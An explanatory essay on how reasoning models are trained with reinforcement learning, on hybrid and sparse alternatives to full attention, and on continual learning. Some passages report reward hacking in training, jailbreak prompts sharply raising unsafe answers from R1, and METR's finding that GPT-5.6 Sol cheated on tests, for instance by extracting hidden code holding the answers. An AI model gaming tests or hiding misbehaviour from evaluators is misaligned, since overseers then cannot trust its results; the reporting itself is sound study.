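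The training program then compared each answer with the others to the same question. If answer i earned reward rᵢ, its advantage was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

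Finally, the program adjusted the parameters to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the rest less likely. It did this by raising the average, over all the answers, of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when it was generated. Once ρᵢ for a good answer passes 1 + ε, raising the answer's probability further doesn't improve the training objective, which limits how much a few lucky samples can change the model. A small penalty also discouraged large departures from a reference copy of the model, which the team updated every 400 steps.

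R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The team had not shown it examples of such checking during reinforcement learning.

### How fast the method spread

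*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites reports on similar training from many other laboratories. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi k1.5 appeared in January 2025, the same month as R1. Reports from ByteDance followed in April, Alibaba in May, and Mistral and MiniMax in June. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

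This speed suggests that builders already had most of what they needed. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm, in February 2024, seven months before o1. GRPO is a simpler version of PPO, a method from 2017. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero also took only about 101,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of the computation for pretraining.

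The later laboratories' results are weaker evidence, however, because those laboratories could copy DeepSeek's published recipe. They could also gain some of the ability without the recipe, by training on a reasoning model's solutions. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own reasoning models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0 per cent.

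DeepSeek may have benefited from OpenAI's work in a similar way. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not add them deliberately. To test whether the method works without this help, they applied it to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. After training, the model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 per cent for the ordinary instruction-trained version, and 18.1 per cent against 4.6 on AIME 2025. The method therefore doesn't depend on copying a reasoning model, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of R1's much higher score came from OpenAI's answers.

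Every other laboratory also learned from the release of o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the money. Builders then adapted quickly, which is good evidence that they can learn a new method fast, but it doesn't show that they could have predicted its results.

### What carried over

The most valuable thing that builders brought with them was the pretrained model, which already wrote some correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

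1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

With a success rate of 15.6 per cent, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on AIME, a model has a 93 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is 1.6 per cent, so nearly all its attempts give it nothing to learn from. Guo and colleagues credit the large amount of mathematics and code in V3's pretraining data with giving the model plausible solutions to choose from. Knowing how to select pretraining text therefore remained useful, even though the reinforcement learning stage needed no text to imitate.

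Much of the engineering carried over too. DeepSeek reused V3's system for scheduling work across chips, and it used the extra-token prediction it had built for pretraining to generate answers faster. But the workload was different, and in a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips generated answers while only 16 updated the model. Running a model quickly, a skill laboratories had needed mainly to serve their users, became a large part of training.

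Builders also still tried methods on a small scale first, with mixed results. DeepSeek's early trials, on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts, failed. As the models' answers grew longer, they became repetitive, and AIME scores hardly improved. A team that stopped there would have concluded that the method didn't work. Later trials on a 30-billion-parameter model went well, which gave DeepSeek the confidence to train the full-sized one.

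Guo and colleagues recommend using sufficiently large models for this reason. But size can't be the only condition, because Alibaba's mathematics model improved with just 7 billion parameters. Its specialised training may have made up for its small size. Builders had to relearn which small experiments they could trust.

### What builders had to drop or relearn

Before R1, builders usually trained a model on human-written answers and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's team skipped the first step for R1-Zero because human solutions often leave out the checking and revising that lead to them. The model still reasoned well, but it mixed Chinese and English in its working and was much weaker at tasks such as following instructions. For R1, the team brought examples back, starting with a small set that improved instruction following but cut the AIME score from 77.9 to 59.0 per cent.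 Later stages raised the score to 79.8 per cent. Skill in preparing demonstrations was still useful, but the team no longer needed human solutions to teach a model to reason.

Chatbot builders usually train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and use its score as the reward. When the team at DeepSeek trained a model on this score for too long, the score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. The model had learned to produce answers that the second network overrated, a problem known as reward hacking. The team therefore used fixed rules to reward reasoning, and added preference scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

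Guo and colleagues also describe two plausible ideas that failed. One was to reward each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, which should give the model more precise feedback. But the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were unreliable, human labels were too expensive to collect at scale, and a network trained to judge the steps was vulnerable to reward hacking.

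The other idea was the tree search behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero. DeepSeek's team had the model divide its answers into parts, and a second network estimated which partial answers were worth continuing. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess game can, so the team capped the number of continuations, which sometimes trapped the search among poor answers. The team also couldn't train a network to judge partial answers well enough for the process to keep improving the way AlphaZero's had. Builders could reuse AlphaZero's principle of learning from final results, but not its search method. The team warns that its failures don't prove either idea unworkable.

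Smaller details of the training recipe also failed to carry over. PPO also needs a network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is difficult when the model may later reverse what it has written. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions. PPO nearly caught up when the team changed the setting to 1, so a builder who trusted the default would have wrongly blamed the algorithm for most of the gap.

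### Predicting a run from its first half

By 2025 builders had published many recipes for reinforcement learning, but no reliable way to tell which would go on improving with more computation. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured the share of correct answers on them. After an early phase, this score R followed an S-shaped curve:

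R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

One recipe can improve faster while another has a higher ceiling. For example, two hypothetical recipes could both start at 0.20 and have B = 1. The faster one has a ceiling of 0.50 and reaches its midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slower one has a ceiling of 0.61 and reaches its midpoint after 4,000.

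| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 7,200 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 50,000 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The quick recipe is still ahead at 4,000 hours, about the length of Khatri and colleagues' first trials. A builder who compared scores at that point would choose the wrong recipe, but fitting both curves might show that the slow recipe had the higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, as did using more problems in each step.

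One of the largest gains came from more precise arithmetic. Laboratories use one program to write answers and another to update the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The difference distorts ρ, the ratio that the update depends on. Builders at MiniMax had traced the problem mainly to the network's last layer and fixed it by calculating that layer with more precise 32-bit numbers. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, this fix raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

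The size of that gain depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Removing the precision fix made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model, apparently because the new recipe was less sensitive to the error. The fix helped again in a larger mixture-of-experts model. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar dependence among the transformer's parts, so separately measured gains are a poor guide in reinforcement learning too.

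For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed it closely. Three shorter runs of the same recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did badly on the same data, predicting a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solved every problem. When the team left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed at 0.645. Builders could still extrapolate from early results, as they had in pretraining, but they needed a new formula.

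This is a much shorter extrapolation than the best ones in pretraining. The long run only doubled the computation used for the fit, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. The formula also assumes a fixed model, fixed training data and stable training. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from broke down after about 3,500 hours because too many answers ran past the length limit. Builders also often change a run partway through. When DeepSeek's team doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's answers at step 8,200, the model's accuracy jumped, which no curve fitted to the earlier steps would have predicted.

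Khatri and colleagues mostly predicted scores on problems like those in the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tried other subjects in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. They also compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale of computation, which has no ceiling. The two fits were often almost identical up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, and the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the S-curve. Early results may therefore not show whether a ceiling is near.

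### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Because this kind of training rewards answers the model has already written, it might only make existing abilities more reliable rather than create new ones. DeepSeek's paper contains support for both views. It describes R1-Zero as developing reasoning strategies by itself, but also concludes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

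Researchers usually test the question by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 5 per cent, but it will almost certainly solve both problems if given 1,024 attempts at each. If training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent, but pass@1024 falls to 50 per cent because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

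According to Cheng and colleagues, Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given a few attempts, but fewer when given many. That year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues found that longer training could widen the range of problems a model solved. Xumeng Wen and colleagues showed that the comparison can also change if researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer, since a model given many attempts may reach some right answers by faulty reasoning.

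Cheng and colleagues found both patterns when they trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially on mathematics tests, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before training, pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On a set of programming problems, training on mathematics alone and training on mathematics and code moved the Qwen model's pass@1024 in opposite directions.

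The team also had the Qwen model answer 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search.

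However, a strategy missing from 16 of the base model's answers may not be new. If the base model uses it 1 per cent of the time, there is an 85 per cent chance that none of the 16 will contain it. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that changing the probabilities of existing strategies is enough to make pass@N rise or fall. The proof shows that better results on BoxNet don't require new strategies, but it doesn't rule out that training creates some, because the mathematical model assumes a fixed set from the start.

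The evidence so far favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing strategies more or less likely, at least on familiar kinds of problem and in models the size of those Cheng and colleagues trained, which had 12 and 14 billion parameters. New abilities may be more common in the much larger models that the largest laboratories train with far more computation.

In practice, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. A model that gets each step of a task right 95 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without error in 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed in 90 per cent of them. A base model that finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt was right.

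The dispute still matters for forecasting. If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has, builders can sample that model many times before training it and get a rough list of what it might learn to do reliably. They would not know which abilities would grow and which would fade. If reinforcement learning regularly creates new strategies, the list would also be incomplete.

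### What happened to behavioural knowledge

Some well-known findings about how language models behave did not hold for reasoning models. Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-3, but Guo and colleagues found that such examples consistently made R1 perform worse, and they advise users to just describe the problem.

Resistance to misuse changed as well. DeepSeek's team tested V3 and R1, which share a base model, on questions that invited unsafe answers. Without an external filter, adding instructions meant to bypass the models' safety training raised the share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 36.4 per cent for V3 and from 25.2 to 85.9 per cent for R1. Someone who knew V3 well could have badly underestimated this weakness in R1. DeepSeek's external filter, an older kind of safeguard, still worked, cutting R1's figure to 4.3 per cent, mostly by refusing to answer.

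Experience with one reasoning model may not help much with another either. Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. But on many tasks in other subjects, one model got better and the other got worse.

Testers have also had trouble measuring what the newest models can do. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, not how long the model can run (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test used more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

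GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's result depended almost entirely on how the cheating was counted.

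| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating doesn't solve the problem, because that removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could report an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

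The cheating resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw in training, and a model that learns from automatic checks could plausibly learn to pass them without doing the task. But METR doesn't trace the behaviour to reinforcement learning, and it thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts can also affect how often a model cheats. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, METR relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

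METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught similar incidents inside the company. A successor that misbehaved less often would be harder to interpret, because it might have become more honest or just better at avoiding detection. METR says that pre-release tests can't distinguish these possibilities without deep access to a developer's internal systems. Builders have that access and outsiders mostly don't, which gives builders an advantage in judging how a model behaves once they have trained it.

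## Attempts to replace full attention

Reinforcement learning changed how builders train a model but not the network's architecture. It also taught models to write much longer answers, and attention requires the most computation on long texts. Several laboratories have therefore replaced much of the attention in their models, and their experience shows how much of builders' knowledge still applies when the transformer's central part changes.

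### Why the cost grows with the square of the length

In full attention, a model compares each token with itself and every earlier token. A text of N tokens therefore needs

N(N + 1) / 2

comparisons, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. Making the text 100 times longer multiplies the work by about 10,000, and every head in every layer repeats it. Grouped-query and latent attention shrink the stored keys and values but leave the number of comparisons unchanged.

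### What the alternatives give up

A sliding window is the simplest way to reduce computation. Each token attends only to the most recent tokens. Three out of four layers in Poolside's smaller model use a window of 512 tokens, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. At 100,000 tokens, such a layer makes about 51 million comparisons, 98 times fewer than full attention. But it can't directly access tokens outside the window, so older information has to reach it through tokens in between or through the remaining full-attention layers.

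Sparse attention keeps the whole text available and lets each token read only a selected part of it. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe a version in which a small selector scores all earlier tokens, groups them into blocks of 128 and picks 16 blocks. Full attention then runs on those 2,048 tokens at most. If the selector misses the relevant block, the layer can't use it. The selector's own work also still grows with the square of the length. For H query heads in G groups, with every query and key d numbers long, the two costs are approximately

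full: 2HdN²
sparse: GdN² + 4HdN × 2,048

With 64 heads in 4 groups, sparse attention needs 14 times less computation at 100,000 tokens and 28 times less at a million. The saving cannot exceed 32 times, because the selector accounts for nearly all of the remaining computation as the context grows.

Linear attention removes the square altogether. Without the softmax, a token's output would be the sum of (q · kⱼ)vⱼ over all earlier tokens j, where q is its query and k and v are their keys and values. The layer can rearrange this sum as

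S q, where S = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ

so it only has to keep the matrix S, called the state, and add to it as each token arrives. With keys and values of 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries per head, however long the text.

The drawback is that stored values interfere with each other. Suppose a layer stores two values under unit-length keys whose dot product is 0.3. Looking up the first key then returns the first value plus 0.3 times the second. Perpendicular keys would avoid this, but at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can all be perpendicular to each other, so some interference is unavoidable in a long text.

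Newer versions manage the state more carefully. Before writing, a layer that uses the "delta rule" looks up what the state already returns for the new key, and adds only a correction:

S′ = Sₜ₋₁D
Sₜ = S′ + β(v − S′k)kᵀ

Here β controls the strength of the correction, and D makes old contents fade. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba uses in its Qwen models, fades a head's whole state at one rate. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a separate rate for each entry of the key. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that this lets KDA keep some information while forgetting the rest.

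State-space layers such as Mamba also carry a fixed-size state, but their designers started from equations for systems that change over time. In Mamba, the current token determines how much of the state to keep, what to write and what to read. Mamba-2 simplifies how the state fades by using one rate per head, which brings it close to linear attention without the delta rule's correction. Like linear attention, it can't look back at a particular earlier token.

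### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax gave its M2 model full attention in every layer, although it had already released large models, including M1, built mostly from linear attention, which takes less compute. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained the decision on 25 October 2025 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun said the main difficulty was finding out how much quality was lost by using linear attention. Small hybrid models, which mixed linear and full attention, had matched full-attention models on the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires a model to combine several facts. The team designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but Sun didn't know whether those tests would predict performance in still larger models,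 or whether the hybrid had other, undetected weaknesses.

Engineering was another reason. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens. But existing programs often left chips idle while data loaded from memory, and linear attention's state was more sensitive to rounding errors than an ordinary cache. M1 also had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning, which the team thought it could have spotted earlier.

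MiniMax tried sliding windows for M2 as well. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives scores for both versions, the last three of them after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into a rare language from materials in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
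| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A builder who tested only up to 32,000 tokens would have found no difference on the word-finding test. The scores support MiniMax's warning about easy tests, but they are for sliding-window attention. The company published no such comparison for linear attention, so outsiders have to rely on its statement that linear attention is weak on multi-hop tasks.

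For the trial, MiniMax took a model that had begun training with full attention and continued its training with windows. Sun reports that the heads that find distant information had formed early in pretraining, and that later training could hardly change them. A model trained with windows from the start might not have had this problem.

Sun had written that the engineering problems looked solvable and that the benefits of linear and sparse attention would emerge as texts grew longer. Many readers nevertheless took the post to mean that efficient attention had failed. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that MiniMax hadn't said this. The objection was right, although tscholak's own team was betting on hybrids.

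### The teams that kept hybrids

Five days after Sun's post, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2025) claimed the first hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons. Moonshot AI trained three models, each with 48 billion parameters, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full (latent) attention throughout. The other two replaced three of every four attention layers, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with KDA. The KDA hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, against 47.2 for full attention. It needed up to 75 per cent less cache, because only a quarter of its layers store keys and values for every token. With a million tokens of context, it generated text up to six times as fast.

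*Kimi Linear* reports that its hybrid took about as long as full attention to read 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but was 2.9 times as fast at a million. Across eight scores from tests with 128,000 tokens, the hybrid averaged 54.5, compared with 52.2 for full attention. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid had also beaten full attention on most short tests, but it fell behind on these long ones, averaging 51.2.

These results don't fully resolve the problem MiniMax reported. The models used only 3 billion parameters per token, and MiniMax had found the problem at a larger scale. Full attention also stayed slightly ahead on three of the eight long-text scores, including Frames (60.5 to 58.8), a test that requires combining facts from several documents. That gap is small enough that it could be noise, but MiniMax had reported a weakness on this kind of task.

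Moonshot AI then used the design at a much larger scale in *Kimi K3*, whose model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 with latent attention. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, K3 ranked fourth of 580 models on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. A hybrid can therefore compete with the strongest models. But the ranking also reflects K3's size, data and training, so it doesn't show what the same model would have scored with full attention.

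*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) provides separate support for KDA. It reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. The team therefore adopted KDA at Moonshot's ratio of three to one. This result supports Moonshot's choice of KDA over Gated DeltaNet, another kind of linear attention, but not its claim to beat full attention.

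Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba-2 layers with a small number of attention layers. MiniMax changed its approach again in June 2026, moving to sparse attention for M3 after testing it against full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Lai and colleagues found similar quality on their benchmarks. At a million tokens, the sparse version processed its input 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. By Sun's own argument, similar scores at this size can't rule out a weakness in M3, which has about four times as many parameters.

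### The leading open models of 2026

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven of the highest-scoring open models as of 22 September 2026. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes three of the models.

| How the model reads earlier text | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Sliding windows, with full attention in 10 of 70 layers | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
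| Mainly sparse or compressed attention | GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Linear attention, with full or latent attention in about every fourth layer | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Linear attention, with sparse attention in about every fourth layer | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, GLM-5.3-Flash |

Five of the eleven models use linear attention, but only in some layers. Every model keeps layers that can look up particular earlier tokens. Full attention also remains competitive. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* uses it throughout and beats GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed OpenAI model, on one test of tool use.

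Hybrid designs have become more common in the survey's wider list of releases, which counts combinations of sliding-window and full attention as hybrids. None of the 6 classified releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand, so these figures show a trend among well-known models rather than market share.

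### What the hybrid teams reused

Most of Moonshot's training recipe carried over to Kimi Linear. The team took its pretraining text from the corpus used for an earlier model, Kimi K2, and kept the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and mixture-of-experts design. It also reused K2's fine-tuning data and an RL algorithm from Kimi k1.5.

The scaling method carried over too. For five model sizes, the team carefully tuned the full-attention version and then used the same settings for the hybrid. The hybrid still reached a given loss with less computation. Narang and colleagues at Google, and later Zhao and colleagues at Tencent, tested transformer modifications with fixed recipes that might have been unfair to the new designs, but here the new design did better even with settings tuned for full attention.

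To choose how many layers to replace, the team compared several ratios using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Three and seven were equally good on the training data. Only the separate validation text, which came from different sources, favoured three.

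Transformer builders' knowledge of how to encode word order did not transfer well to Moonshot's hybrid. They had settled on rotating queries and keys, but the hybrid did better when its attention layers had no position encoding and KDA handled word order. With rotation, its average score on long-text tests fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below full attention. Rotation hardly affected scores on short-text tests, so builders who ran only those could have kept it without noticing the harm.

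Poolside chose its sliding windows by testing them on a small stand-in model, the kind of experiment that had misled MiniMax.

### What they had to rebuild

The programs that run attention on chips, known as kernels, had to change because a recurrent state needs different calculations from a list of keys and values. Moonshot wrote its own kernels for KDA, and *FlashQLA* (2026) introduced new ones for Gated DeltaNet as late as November 2026. MiniMax chose sparse attention for M3 partly because it could reuse more of the existing software and hardware. Sparse attention still needed new kernels, and cutting computation 28-fold made reading only 14 times as fast.

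Serving the models to users took more work than Moonshot's first paper suggested. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their design needed no changes to caching or scheduling. But vLLM (2026), a project that makes software for serving models, reported that one common form of caching had required "core changes" for K3. LMSYS (2026), which develops similar software, found that most of its usual assumptions failed in at least one place.

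The caching problem arises because many requests begin with the same text, such as a long instruction or the earlier part of a conversation. With full attention, a server can keep the keys and values for that text and reuse them up to the point where a new request differs. A recurrent model overwrites its state as it processes text, so the server can restart only from a point where it saved a copy.

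Speculative decoding runs into the same difficulty. A small model guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them together. If the large model rejects a guess, an ordinary cache can drop the last entries, but a recurrent state already includes them. LMSYS stores the recent inputs and replays the accepted ones, which takes about 1/32 of the memory needed to save a copy of the state at every step. For a single user, speculative decoding raised K3's speed from about 113 to 423 tokens per second. Nine months earlier, Sun had correctly listed both problems as solvable.

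Builders also had to relearn when the new design saves memory. K3 has 96 attention heads, and if each keeps a state of 128 by 128 numbers, a KDA layer stores about 1.6 million numbers. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that a latent-attention layer in Kimi Linear stores 576 numbers per token. At that rate, the KDA layer would save memory only on texts longer than about 2,700 tokens.

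### Interpretability tools on recurrent models

Some behavioural knowledge comes from tools that examine a model's internal calculations. For *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose tried several such tools, made for transformers, on Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent language model. They used them to steer a model's behaviour by changing its internal numbers, to read its developing prediction from the middle layers, and to look for correct answers inside models fine-tuned to give wrong ones. Most of the tools worked, and the team could improve steering by also changing the recurrent state.

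This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models were small by today's standards, and the tools mostly use the numbers passed between layers, which both kinds of network have. A tool that reads attention weights can't be applied directly to a recurrent layer, which never calculates them, although researchers can derive similar weights from the layer's equations.

Hybrids may also have patterns that full-attention models lack. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes unusually large internal values that spike before the attention layers and level off between spikes. Researchers had already found such values in ordinary transformers, but a pattern that follows the spacing of the attention layers would be new to someone who had studied only full attention. The basic tools for studying transformers can therefore carry over to hybrids even if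 some of the findings don't.

### Diffusion language models

All these designs still write one token after another. Diffusion language models are a larger departure. A common kind starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of them and repeats until no blanks remain. Developers train it to predict randomly hidden tokens in ordinary text, often using a transformer whose attention covers both earlier and later tokens. Much of what builders know about data, attention and large training runs therefore still applies. But the ordinary key-value cache no longer works, because filling in a later token can change the calculations for earlier ones. Reinforcement learning is also harder, because DeepSeek's method compares an answer's probability before and after an update. With a next-token model, builders can calculate that probability by multiplying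 the probabilities of the answer's tokens. They usually have to estimate it for a diffusion model, which can fill in the same answer in many orders.

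## Models that keep learning after release

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before anyone uses it, whether the model uses full attention, linear attention or diffusion. Continual learning would remove that boundary between training and use, but people apply the term to several different practices, some of which keep the boundary.

### Notes, retraining and learning in use

In the mildest form of learning after release, an agent records what worked, and a program adds those notes to the agent's input the next time. The model's weights don't change. *Learning on the Job* (2026) calls this "continual learning".

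A developer can also retrain a shared model frequently. Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns users' interactions with its coding agent, Composer, into training rewards and produces a new version about every five hours. daily.dev reports that with this process, users kept 2.28 per cent more of Composer 1.5's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* (2025) reports that Tab's learning cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

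The most radical form of continued learning changes a model's weights while it is working, with no release in between. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with retraining, using the example of a chatbot that its developer updates every hour. At any given moment, that chatbot is the same for every user, whereas each person's brain learns from that person's own life. If models learned as brains do, two users could soon have models that behave differently.

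### Catastrophic forgetting

The main obstacle to changing a model's weights repeatedly is that new training can destroy what the model has already learned. Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and computes ax + by. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the right answer 2, which the model outputs when a = b = 1. Task B has the input (1, 0) and the right answer 3. Training on task B alone raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by zero. The model now outputs 4 on task A. Training on a mixture of the two tasks would find a = 3 and b = −1, which solves both, but task B alone doesn't favour any value of b over another.

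Builders avoid the problem in pretraining by mixing their data. After release, they can replay old material alongside the new, but the amount to replay keeps growing.

Forgetting can be severe even when a model learns only a few facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one at a time. For example, it was taught that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on repeated statements of each fact, the final model correctly answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46 per cent. The original model scored 91 per cent with the relevant fact in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

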